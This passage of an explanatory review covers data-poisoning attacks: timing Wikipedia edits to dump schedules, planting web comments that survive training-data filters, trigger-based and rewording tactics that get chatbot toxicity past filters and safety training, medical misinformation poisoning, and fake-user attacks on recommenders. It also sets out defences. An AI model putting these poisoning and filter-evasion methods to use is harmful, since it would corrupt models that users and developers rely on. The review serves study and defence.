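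The paper describes this as the ability to poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which would require editing every article once within a day. Edit limits and bans would stop a real attacker long before that, so the figure is more useful as the chance that any one edit succeeds. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits. The estimate is cautious in some ways, since the team assumed the least favourable copying time within each interval and allowed only one attempt per article. But they made no edits and inferred the speed of reverts from editors' comments. Nobody knows how quickly volunteers would respond to thousands of planted edits on the same day.

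The same method gave success rates from 0.95% to 25.3% for 35 other languages, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of those languages were easier targets than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing more predictable. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Carlini's team proposed two defences. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when any one of them will be copied. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so this would protect roughly 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%, of the articles. The second is to hold each copy for a day and apply any reverts by trusted editors before releasing it. The team found that editors catch half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Someone with many accounts could weaken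 the first defence by restoring the edit every time an editor removed it.

Neither defence appears in the public records of how Wikipedia now makes its dumps, although the process has changed. The mid-month dump ended in January 2026, leaving one a month, according to *Publish Dumps 2* (2026), a work ticket from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site. The Foundation also released a new export, built from a table of current page versions that its engineers (2025) set up to update daily. The new export may have made the old method of prediction unworkable, or it may have given attackers another schedule to learn. The older dump of article text is still published, so the original weakness may remain there.

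The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) added SHA-256 hashes to the new files. Users can check these to confirm that a download arrived intact, but they don't help against frontrunning, because the Foundation computes them after the bad edit is in the file.

Some developers can avoid the problem by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, instead of relying on the public schedule. Its customers can take snapshots when they choose or receive every change as it happens. An attacker can't time an edit for a snapshot whose date only the customer knows, and a customer who receives every change will also receive the revert.

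A one-day waiting period would still miss slow reverts. In one Wikimedia Foundation count, 35.4% of 467 million reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit they undid. Bulk edits by bots probably explain much of this, since the highest rates were all in Wiktionary, the Foundation's dictionary project. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long vandalism lasts.

### Edits that nobody has reason to remove

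The timing of a Wikipedia edit doesn't matter if the edit follows the site's rules. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about supermarkets, restaurant chains and politicians. The edits are advocacy and the facts they add are accurate, but they show what persistent editors might achieve without vandalism.

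The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 unrelated passages from Wikipedia. They then estimated how much each passage had helped the model with 80 questions about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages came from the edits. On 90 general questions about the same subjects, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, about what chance would produce. The most influential passages contained concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's deadline for switching to cage-free eggs. Brief statements of a politician's position had little influence.

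The evidence from Brazilek and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how models handle its topic. The edits made up half of the training documents, but in a real pretraining set they would be mixed with billions of others. The unrelated passages contained nothing about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have had the same effect. The team measured how well the model predicted text, and a change in that measure may not affect what a chatbot tells people.

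### Posting comments across the web

The kettle maker would struggle to keep praise for its product on Wikipedia, but many other sites let strangers comment on their articles. Graf and colleagues multiplied three probabilities to estimate how often such comments would reach a training set. They made a private copy of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl collection, replaced existing comments in the copy with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

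| What has to happen | Share that gets through | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | 0.13% |

The last step applies three filters. About 28.8% of pages passed rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality classifier, so about 5.5% passed all three. Across all the steps, about 0.13% of pages get through (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013). An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013).

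Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. Someone who targeted only pages with comments would succeed about 4% of the time (0.719 × 0.055) and would need about 6,300 comments. If they also kept to English pages, the language check would remove few of them, and the success rate would approach 10%, provided English pages pass the remaining filters about as often as other pages.

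Other obstacles push the number back up, and Graf's team didn't measure them. Moderators and spam filters remove comments. A crawler also has to visit the page after the comment appears, whereas the simulation used only pages that Common Crawl had already collected. Many sites also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with commenting software, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without one. The team confirmed on a private installation of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, that automated comments appear in the page and in the extracted text. They posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them.

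The result also depends on which developer's filters process the page. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through reconstructions of the filters used for three open datasets. The C4 filters kept 15.3% of the pages, the FineWeb filters kept 8.7%, and the DCLM-baseline filters kept 0.2%. An estimate based on Dolma 3 alone could therefore be far off for another developer.

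The content of the comment seems to matter much less. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the same kind of page with its original comments, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but the pass rate did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a 38-word comment barely changes the score of a long article.

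Graf's team point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl contains more documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit because it assumes an attacker plants a comment on every page that has comments. They add that an attacker could saturate a language with little online text more easily than English.

Buying adverts would not get the kettle maker's content into the data. The team found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. Advertising networks fill most slots only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running that code.

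### Poison already in public datasets

People who run their own websites have already gotten some deliberately bad material into public training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of tools built by opponents of AI. Some are crawler traps, which generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time. Another is a poisoning service that gives website owners text and code with deliberate errors to show AI crawlers in place of their real pages.

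In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites running such tools, all belonging to the tools' developers. It stored no tool output from five other sites that Reddit users had disclosed, for reasons such as the sites blocking AI crawlers or returning only error messages. One page captured from a trap in 2025 also made it into FineWeb. This text is machine-generated nonsense about baseball and Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The page was one of 36 from that trap in the two crawls the researchers searched, which is close to the 3% their rebuilt filters had predicted would get through. This is some reassurance that such simulations are realistic, although one page is very thin evidence.

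The filters did not distinguish false content from true. Annotators found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the poisoning service's code, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Someone would first have to upload the service's code to a public repository, since StarCoder2 does not learn code from web pages. The service's text did worse under some filters, but mostly because it looked like technical documentation, and real documentation did worse still. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained no models, so they cannot say whether any of this material has changed one.

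### What the comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. For each of three pairs of rivals (Boeing and Airbus, Citroën and Renault, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side. They mixed 40 into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. A model's score was the share of test questions on which it leaned towards the favoured company, so an unbiased model would score around 50%.

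The table shows how many percentage points the score rose, compared with a clean model of the same size, when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the bias was about the same at every model size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept around 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. The 2.6 points left in the largest model may not mean much, because the figure was still 2.3 points with a hundredth of the poison, and with 20 test questions per pair, chance could easily affect the results. The format most like an ordinary comment, which didn't label the question and answer, left no bias in the largest model.

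Even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, required a lot of text: about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering tests. At that rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still leaned 11.2 points towards the favoured company before post-training. If 4% of comments survive, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 of them to get this effect, and post-training would then remove most of it.

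The effect fades with model size, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their agent backdoor became much stronger in larger models. One likely reason is that clean post-training data never contains the backdoor's trigger, while a preference for Boeing shows up in answers to ordinary questions, which post-training changes.

The form of the poison may matter too, as it did in Hu's study, where stated facts outlasted sample conversations. All of Graf's poison, even the unlabelled kind, consisted of a question followed by an answer, so it may have taught the models a way of replying more than a belief about aircraft. Larger models may also learn more from each clean example in post-training, just as Souly and colleagues suggest they do from each poisoned one. If so, larger models would move further from the poison, because Graf's team used the same post-training recipe at every size.

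None of this fully explains why product preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters in the earlier study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. That team used far less poison, an estimated one million tokens per comparison, versus roughly 52 million in Graf's heaviest run at 1.3 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data and methods, and Graf's tested only three pairs of companies. Until someone tests both setups on the same models, it's hard to know which result the kettle maker should expect.

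### Rewriting and the 250-document figure

Developers can have a language model rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, a newer step that could remove some kinds of poison by accident. Graf and colleagues tested this by having a small commercial model paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. Poison meant to defeat safety training kept its trigger in 6.7%, although the harmful content survived in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, since a faithful paraphrase preserves a false claim.

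This makes the estimate of 190,000 pages less meaningful than it looks. The 250-document threshold comes from an attack that taught models to produce gibberish, and rewriting removes gibberish. Souly's documents were also much longer than comments. At around 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or a thirtieth of the text in Souly's attack. Matching that attack's 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, so an attacker would have to post some 210,000 at the 4% survival rate. Claims suit comments better than gibberish does because they are short and survive rewriting, but there is no evidence that 250 of them would change what a finished chatbot says.

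### Filtering out comments

Hashes and waiting periods do little to protect Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues note that it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no reliable editor to catch bad changes. Ordinary pages also change all the time for legitimate reasons.

Graf and colleagues suggest comment-aware extraction, in which the software that turns web pages into text identifies comments and either drops them or filters them separately. A separate filter would assess a 38-word comment without the long, respectable article above it. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

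In 2026, the open datasets do not seem to use comment-aware extraction. Dolma 3 and DCLM both rely on an extraction program that kept 71.9% of the planted comments in Graf's tests. Graf's team also report that current filters generally work on whole pages, without separating an article from the comments below it. Commercial developers publish too little about their filters to show whether they do better.

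Websites could reduce poisoned comments by requiring logins, limiting how fast one visitor can post, and flagging repetitive comments. Many comment pages run on WordPress, so changing its default settings could have a large effect. A developer who removed visitors' posts from training data would lose whole forum pages, because those posts are the main text.

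## Can planted hateful or harmful text make a model repeat it?

Planted text can make a chatbot repeat hateful or harmful content if the developer retrains it on users' messages and does little to filter them. In one experiment, attackers put abuse into 30% of the conversations that a small chatbot learned from, and the chatbot then gave toxic replies to 22% of harmless messages. Planting hate through the web is harder because the web already contains plenty of it and developers train finished chatbots not to reproduce it. That training is less effective against abuse tied to a trigger, or against false claims written in a calm, factual tone.

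### Microsoft's Tay

The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It imitated a teenage girl's slang, and Microsoft wanted it to pick up more language from the people it talked to. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), someone posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan a few hours after the launch and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay was soon praising Hitler, and Fortune (2016) reported that it denied the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 95,000 tweets.

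Much of this required no learning. Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to after the words "repeat after me", so anyone could dictate a slur. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest copied users, according to its 2016 article, preserved by the AI Incident Database. But users hadn't dictated some of the stranger tweets. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed what the trolls taught it. The reply could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to train Tay before the launch.

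Microsoft's own statements point both ways. One blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", as quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft chatbot snafu shows our robot overlords aren't ready yet* (2016), which sounds like the repeat function. Another, quoted by Fortune, was "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said that attackers had exploited a vulnerability, but Dave Lee's BBC report *Tay* (2016) noted that it did not explain what the vulnerability was. It is not even clear whether Microsoft built the repeat function or Tay learned it, according to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*

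The public record therefore doesn't show how often Tay's model was updated, whether the abuse entered its training data, or how many of the offensive tweets resulted from learning. Tay is weak evidence that strangers can corrupt a public chatbot by changing its model, though it is good evidence that they will try to corrupt one within hours.

### Chatbots that retrain on their conversations

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) cites Tay as a real case of the attack it tests in the laboratory. The paper studies dialog-based learning, in which a developer periodically retrains a chatbot on its recent conversations. Developers normally train it only on what users wrote, because a chatbot that learned from its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. This helps an attacker who poses as a user, because the chatbot learns to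 imitate the attacker's messages.

The team attacked two small chatbots. They built the first, the 140-million-parameter DD-BART, from about 13,000 everyday conversations on sites for people learning English. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show traits such as empathy. For each target, the team generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations, with other chatbots playing the ordinary users. An automated agent inserted abuse into between 1% and 40% of the conversations. The team retrained each target five times on random halves of the data.

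Abuse that fitted the conversation usually worked better than random abusive tweets. The table shows the share of toxic replies after an attack by a chatbot the team trained on toxic Reddit comments.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, harmless messages | DD-BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
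| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

At the 1% rate, a polite user would hardly have noticed the attack, but both chatbots had started to give toxic replies to abusive test messages. Those messages came from Reddit threads in which the next reply was also toxic, so the columns for them are close to a worst case. However, the classifier that counted toxic replies had missed about a third of toxic comments in its own tests, so the true rates may be higher.

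Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot was less affected by the planted text because its training conversations were carefully chosen. That is plausible, but BlenderBot was also larger, and the team retrained it with different settings, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

A 30% share would be hard to reach on a popular service. If a developer retrained on a million conversations, the attacker would have to take part in 300,000 of them. A new chatbot with few users is an easier target. The team did not model accounts, so their results don't show how many fake accounts such an attack needs or how soon a platform would notice them. They also simulated only one round of retraining, on models much smaller than today's chatbots.

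Later work covers toxicity that is harder to spot. *Optimus* (2025), which poisoned the fine-tuning data of three chatbots, includes replies that agree with a toxic statement. A reply such as "You're right" contains no insult, so a filter that checks each reply on its own would miss it.

### Getting abuse past a filter

The obvious defence is to run a toxicity classifier over the conversations and discard the abusive ones before training. Weeks and colleagues tried this with 30% of conversations poisoned. DD-BART's toxic replies to abusive messages fell from 60.5% to 5.9%, and its toxic replies to harmless messages fell to zero. However, the test was biased in the filter's favour, because the team used the same classifier to clean the data and to score the replies, and it would probably overlook the same kinds of abuse both times.

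The researchers also tried Perspective API, a widely used commercial moderation tool. It caught only 17.3% of the planted abuse at its recommended setting, so they made it stricter. Toxic replies to abusive messages then fell to 10.9%.

Next, the team assumed that the attacker knew about the filter and replaced words with synonyms until a different toxicity classifier no longer flagged the text. DD-BART then gave toxic replies to 36.7% of abusive messages and 8.0% of harmless ones, even though the developer had filtered the training data. A second filter, which checked replies before the chatbot sent them, lowered those figures to 18.2% and 1.7%. Without any filter, the reworded toxic text was almost as effective as the original.

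A filter also works less well when its makers didn't anticipate the kind of abuse. A filter the team trained only on insults caught 70% of the abuse planted in DD-BART's conversations, while the broader classifier caught 97%.

### False medical claims

Toxicity filters don't catch a false statement about vaccines written in the style of a medical article. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced a small part of a popular pretraining dataset with invented medical misinformation, trained models on the altered data, and checked the models' output for harmful claims.

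Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation increased harmful answers by 4.8%. Zhang, Rando and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training with the same share of poisoned data, but the misinformation needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. The increase is small, and because the researchers did not poison a commercial chatbot, it is hard to say how much of it would remain after such a product's post-training. NYU Langone's summary of the study attributes the weakness to medical models' dependence on unverified text from the internet.

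The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o also kept roughly its normal scores after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data. A benchmark tests knowledge across a whole field, so a model can be wrong about the one subject an attacker chose and still get a good overall score. A developer who relied on those scores would release the poisoned model.

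Alber's team proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and looks for each one in the graph, and flags those it can't find. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall *R*, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with precision *P*, the share of its flags that are correct:

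F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Solving for *P* gives about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The check doesn't change the model, and it may flag a correct claim based on research newer than its database. It also suits medicine better than most subjects, because there is no agreed database of true statements about politics or ethnic groups.

Models can also repeat medical falsehoods when nobody has poisoned their training data, so a harmful answer is poor evidence of poisoning. In February 2026, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* described tests of nine leading language models with more than a million prompts. The models sometimes repeated false claims that the researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions.

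### Hate that is already on the web

Models also learn hate speech that no attacker planted. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) found that public chatbots gave toxic replies even to some harmless questions, and its researchers built a program to find such questions automatically. Larger datasets can contain a higher rate of hateful content. *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, compared captions from two LAION image datasets, one of 400 million pictures and one of 2 billion, and found that the rate was nearly 12% higher in the larger one.

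Post-training suppresses most toxic output. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents in the model's English pretraining data as probably toxic. Meta chose not to filter them out. On a test that uses prompts about minority groups, the largest pretrained model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time. After post-training, the chat version did so 0.01% of the time.

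Judging by these figures, adding more ordinary hate speech to the web would probably achieve little. If an attacker planted 0.001% of the training documents, there would be one planted document for every 200 or so toxic ones already there. Post-training would then work against all of them, since it teaches the model to avoid hateful replies wherever it learned them.

Training on a moderate amount of toxic text may even make a model's toxicity easier to reduce. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of clean web text and posts from 4chan. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which made it easier to suppress. The team suppressed it by shifting each model's internal activity away from the direction associated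 with toxic text as it generated text. After this treatment, models trained with some toxic data were less toxic than those trained on clean text alone, and lost less of their general ability.

A model trained on very little hate speech has no distinct representation of it, so attempts to remove it also disturb other things the model has learned. The experiment used small models and openly abusive posts that the researchers knew to look for. It doesn't suggest that planted medical falsehoods would be as easy to remove, because nothing would lead a model to represent a false claim about a vaccine differently from the true statements around it.

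### What toxicity filters remove

Crude filters meant to keep hate speech out of pretraining data can also remove the speech of the people they are supposed to protect. C4, a large web dataset that Google built, left out every page that contained a word on a blocklist. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned being gay or lesbian, many of which were not offensive.

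Filtering with word lists can remove a group's own conversations along with attacks on it, because both may contain the same words. Trained classifiers can make a similar mistake. The names of minority groups appear so often in abusive examples that a classifier may learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Meta gave the risk of erasing groups from the data as one reason for leaving Llama 2's pretraining data unfiltered.

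Over-filtering could also make poisoning easier. If a filter removes much of what a community writes about itself, fewer genuine documents remain to contradict a false claim about that community. An attacker who words the claim politely may get it past the same filter. No experiment described here has measured this effect, but it follows from how competing texts about a subject affect what a model learns.

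Blocking topics in the finished chatbot has a similar drawback. According to IEEE Spectrum, Microsoft designed Tay's successor, Zo, to shut down conversations about subjects such as politics and religion. This left trolls fewer topics to exploit, but it also prevented people from talking to Zo about their own faith.

### Hate behind a trigger

A trigger makes planted abuse much more effective in a chatbot that retrains on its conversations. Weeks and colleagues taught the chatbot DD-BART to respond with abuse when a particular word appeared. With 10% of conversations poisoned, it gave toxic replies to 74.8% of harmless messages that contained the word and 1.3% of those that didn't. An attack without a trigger produced toxic replies to 3.4% of harmless messages at the same poisoning rate.

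Even with 30% of conversations poisoned, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to the trigger only 2.2% of the time. The rate rose to 99.5% when the attacking agent used more repetitive abuse, but software that removes near-duplicates can find repetitive poison more easily.

Filtering the training data worked better against these backdoors than against the general attack. It cut the trigger's success rate to 0.02% in both chatbots, probably because a backdoor needs many examples linking the trigger to abuse and the filter removed most of them. Rewording the abuse raised the success rate to 46.6% in DD-BART but only 2.8% in BlenderBot.

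These chatbots had no safety training after the attack. Mainstream chatbots go through it, so an attacker who wants one to produce hateful text faces a trade-off in choosing the trigger. A backdoor triggered by a rare string is more likely to survive safety training, but ordinary users won't set it off. Using the name of an ethnic group as the trigger would reach many more people, but safety training includes many questions about ethnic groups, and each polite answer weakens the planted link between the name and the hateful text. The name would work better as a trigger in a model that somebody releases or adapts without safety training.

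## How do fake ratings and views change what a recommender shows?

A recommender learns which products go together from the people who view or rate them. Fake users can therefore tie an unknown product to things that real people already like, and the recommender will start showing it to those people. In tests on public datasets, adding fake users equal to 1% of the real ones put an item in the top ten recommendations for more than 40% of real users in some cases and less than 1% in others. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) used automated page views to get items of their choice onto live recommendation lists at YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

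### Recommending from shared visits

Many shopping sites show a list with a title such as "People who viewed this also viewed". The site can produce one by counting the visitors to each item and the visitors that each pair of items shares. A formula that Amazon's engineers published, as Yang and colleagues describe it, turns these counts into a similarity score:

similarity(A, B) = (visitors to both) / √(visitors to A × visitors to B)

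The division corrects for popularity, since a bestseller shares some visitors with almost everything. When a shopper opens the page for item A, the site shows the few items most similar to A.

Suppose the kettle maker wants its kettle on the page of a popular toaster with 10,000 visitors. The last item on the toaster's list is a bread bin with 2,500 visitors, 500 of whom also visited the toaster. Its similarity to the toaster is 500/√(10,000 × 2,500), or 0.1. The kettle has 100 visitors, and none of them looked at the toaster. If *m* fake accounts now visit both pages, the kettle displaces the bread bin once

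*m*/√((10,000 + *m*)(100 + *m*)) > 500/√((10,000 + *m*) × 2,500)

The toaster's audience appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, which leaves *m*/√(100 + *m*) > 10. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 162.

If the kettle already had 10,000 visitors who had ignored the toaster, the condition would be *m*/√(10,000 + *m*) > 10, and the company would need 1,052 fake accounts. Every genuine visitor who skips the toaster counts as evidence that the two products don't belong together. Obscure items have few such visitors, so promoting them takes the fewest fake accounts.

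YouTube once used a formula that divides by the product of the two audience sizes without taking the square root. This widens the gap between the obscure kettle, which would need 26 fake visitors, and the well-known one, which would need 2,501. A video that nobody had watched would need only one shared viewing. YouTube avoided recommending such videos by excluding any below a minimum number of views.

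A minimum like this makes very obscure products harder to promote. If the shopping site ignored items with fewer than 500 visitors, the kettle with 100 would need 400 fake ones to qualify. Under the square-root formula, the product needing the fewest fake visitors would then be one with about 276 real visitors, which would need 224 more.

These calculations don't include the site's total number of users, so the 162 accounts would be enough on a site with a million users or a billion, provided that the toaster's list was the same. A poisoning rate given as a share of users can therefore make an attack on a large site look harder than it is.

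### Tests on five live websites

An attacker who can make only a limited number of fake visits must choose which pages to target. Yang and colleagues used an inequality like the one above to calculate how many fake visits it would take to get onto each page's list, and they measured the benefit by the page's share of all visits. They then chose the pages with the largest total benefit for a fixed number of fake visits. In a simulation with 100,000 items, this worked better than targeting the most popular pages or random ones. An attacker who could see only the recommendation lists, and had to guess how popular each item was, still gained almost a third as much exposure as one who knew everything.

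They then used a single computer to try the method on real websites. They spent about a week estimating the numbers the sites kept hidden and three weeks making fake visits. On each site, they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote.

| Site | Places on the list | Pool of items | Accounts used | Result for promoted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | About 100,000 videos | None reported | On the lists of more than 200 videos each, on average |
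| eBay | 5 | Over 7,000 products | 10 fake accounts | Worked, but less often than on YouTube |
| Amazon | 4 | Not stated | None reported | Worked on products that rarely sell |
| Yelp | 3 | Over 4,000 restaurants | Several fake accounts | On the lists of more than 20 restaurants each, on average |
| LinkedIn | Not stated | About 1,200 people | 5 real people's accounts | On about 15 more lists each, on average |

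On YouTube, more than half of the attempts to get a promoted video onto another video's recommendation list succeeded. On average, the videos whose lists included a given promoted video had more than 600,000 views in total, or roughly 3,000 each. Those views came before the attack, and nobody measured how many people saw the new recommendation. The team chose videos with between 500 and 10,000 views because more popular ones would have needed more fake visits than their computer could make.

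The attack had further limits on the other sites. eBay gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, so the team had to open accounts there. Amazon based its list on views only for products that had sold fewer than about five times in a certain period. Once sales rose, it switched to a list based on purchases, which the team did not attack because they would have had to buy the products. Their results exclude any product whose list switched during the test. On Yelp, some restaurants kept their places whatever the team did, possibly because they had paid for those places.

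Demoting an item took more fake visits than promoting one. An attacker can't delete genuine visits to a rival's product, so they can push it off a list only by moving several lower-ranked products above it.

Another test covered YouTube's personal recommendations. To avoid affecting real viewers, the team set up 25 dummy accounts and had each one watch up to 100 videos and like or subscribe to some of them. The team then made fake visits that linked a target video to the ones the dummy accounts had publicly liked or subscribed to. The more fake visits it made, the more dummy accounts had the target on the first page of their recommendations.

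These tests are the most direct evidence that fake views could change recommendations on real sites, but they are almost a decade old. Google's researchers had by then described a newer deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. They reported the weakness to all five companies.

### Recommending from ratings

Counting shared visits compares two items at a time. Matrix factorisation, a method that Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, describe as widely deployed, uses the whole table of users' ratings at once. It gives each user *u* a list of numbers, or vector, **x**ᵤ, and each item *i* a vector **y**ᵢ of the same length. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

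predicted rating = **x**ᵤ · **y**ᵢ

For example, if a shopper's vector is (2, 1) and the kettle's is (1.5, 1), the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 stars. The first number might turn out to reflect an interest in kitchen gadgets, but nobody assigns these meanings. The software finds the vectors by minimising

Σ (*r*ᵤᵢ − **x**ᵤ · **y**ᵢ)² + λ(Σ‖**x**ᵤ‖² + Σ‖**y**ᵢ‖²)

The first part adds up the squared errors on the ratings *r*ᵤᵢ that users have given. The second penalises large numbers, which keeps the system from fitting a handful of ratings too closely. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system then uses the vectors to fill in the missing ratings.

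Fake ratings count toward the sum of errors just as real ones do. Suppose the kettle maker's fake customers rate toasters the way toaster enthusiasts do, and also give the kettle five stars. Training will give these accounts vectors similar to those of real enthusiasts. To fit the five-star ratings, it must also give the kettle a vector that produces a high number when multiplied by theirs. The real enthusiasts then get a high predicted rating for a kettle they have never seen. If the kettle has few genuine ratings, they will do little to offset the fake ones.

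### The attack as an optimisation

The company still has to decide what else its fake customers should rate. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, put the problem in a form that applies to any recommender. An attacker with *m* fake users and a target item *t* chooses all their ratings so as to

maximise *h*(*t*)

subject to two limits: each fake user rates at most *n* items besides the target, and every rating is a whole number from 0 to the maximum score, where 0 means no rating. The quantity *h*(*t*) is the hit rate, the share of real users whose recommendations include the target after the system has trained on the fake ratings along with the real ones. The limits reflect the difficulty of running many accounts and the suspicion that an account with thousands of ratings would attract.

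Nobody can find the best set of fake ratings exactly for a realistic dataset. There are about 10³³ ways to choose ten items from a catalogue of 10,000, even before choosing their scores, and testing each one would mean retraining the recommender. Researchers therefore simplify the problem by adding fake users one at a time and allowing fractional ratings during the calculation. They also replace the hit rate with a smoother measure that improves as the target moves up people's lists, so they can calculate which small changes help.

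Both of Fang's teams use the result only to decide which items a fake user should rate. They then draw each item's score from the range of scores real users gave it, and give the target item the maximum score. This makes the fake users similar to a larger number of real users.

### From random profiles to optimised ones

In two early attacks, which Fang and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl, each fake user gives the target the top score and rates other items picked at random. One attack bases the scores for those other items on the average across the whole site, and the other uses each item's own average. In a later version, the bandwagon attack, fake users also rate some popular items so that they have more in common with real users.

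Each optimised attack is designed for one kind of recommender. The 2018 attack is aimed at systems that treat ratings as links between users and items. Such a system follows links at random from a user, occasionally returning to that user, and recommends the items it reaches most. The 2020 attack is aimed at matrix factorisation and concentrates on the 400 real users with the most influence on the target item's predicted ratings. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), Huang, Mu and colleagues attacked a neural network that combines matrix factorisation with layers that can learn more complicated patterns. They trained a copy of the recommender to favour the target item, then used the copy's predictions to choose what the fake users should rate.

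The table shows hit rates for top-ten lists when there were 1% as many fake users as real ones. The targets were randomly chosen items.

| Recommender and year of study | Data | Real ratings per item | Fake users | No attack | Random profiles | Optimised profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based, 2018 | MovieLens films | 59 | 9 | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| Graph-based, 2018 | Amazon video | 4.5 | 51 | 0.19% | 3.77% | 6.25% |
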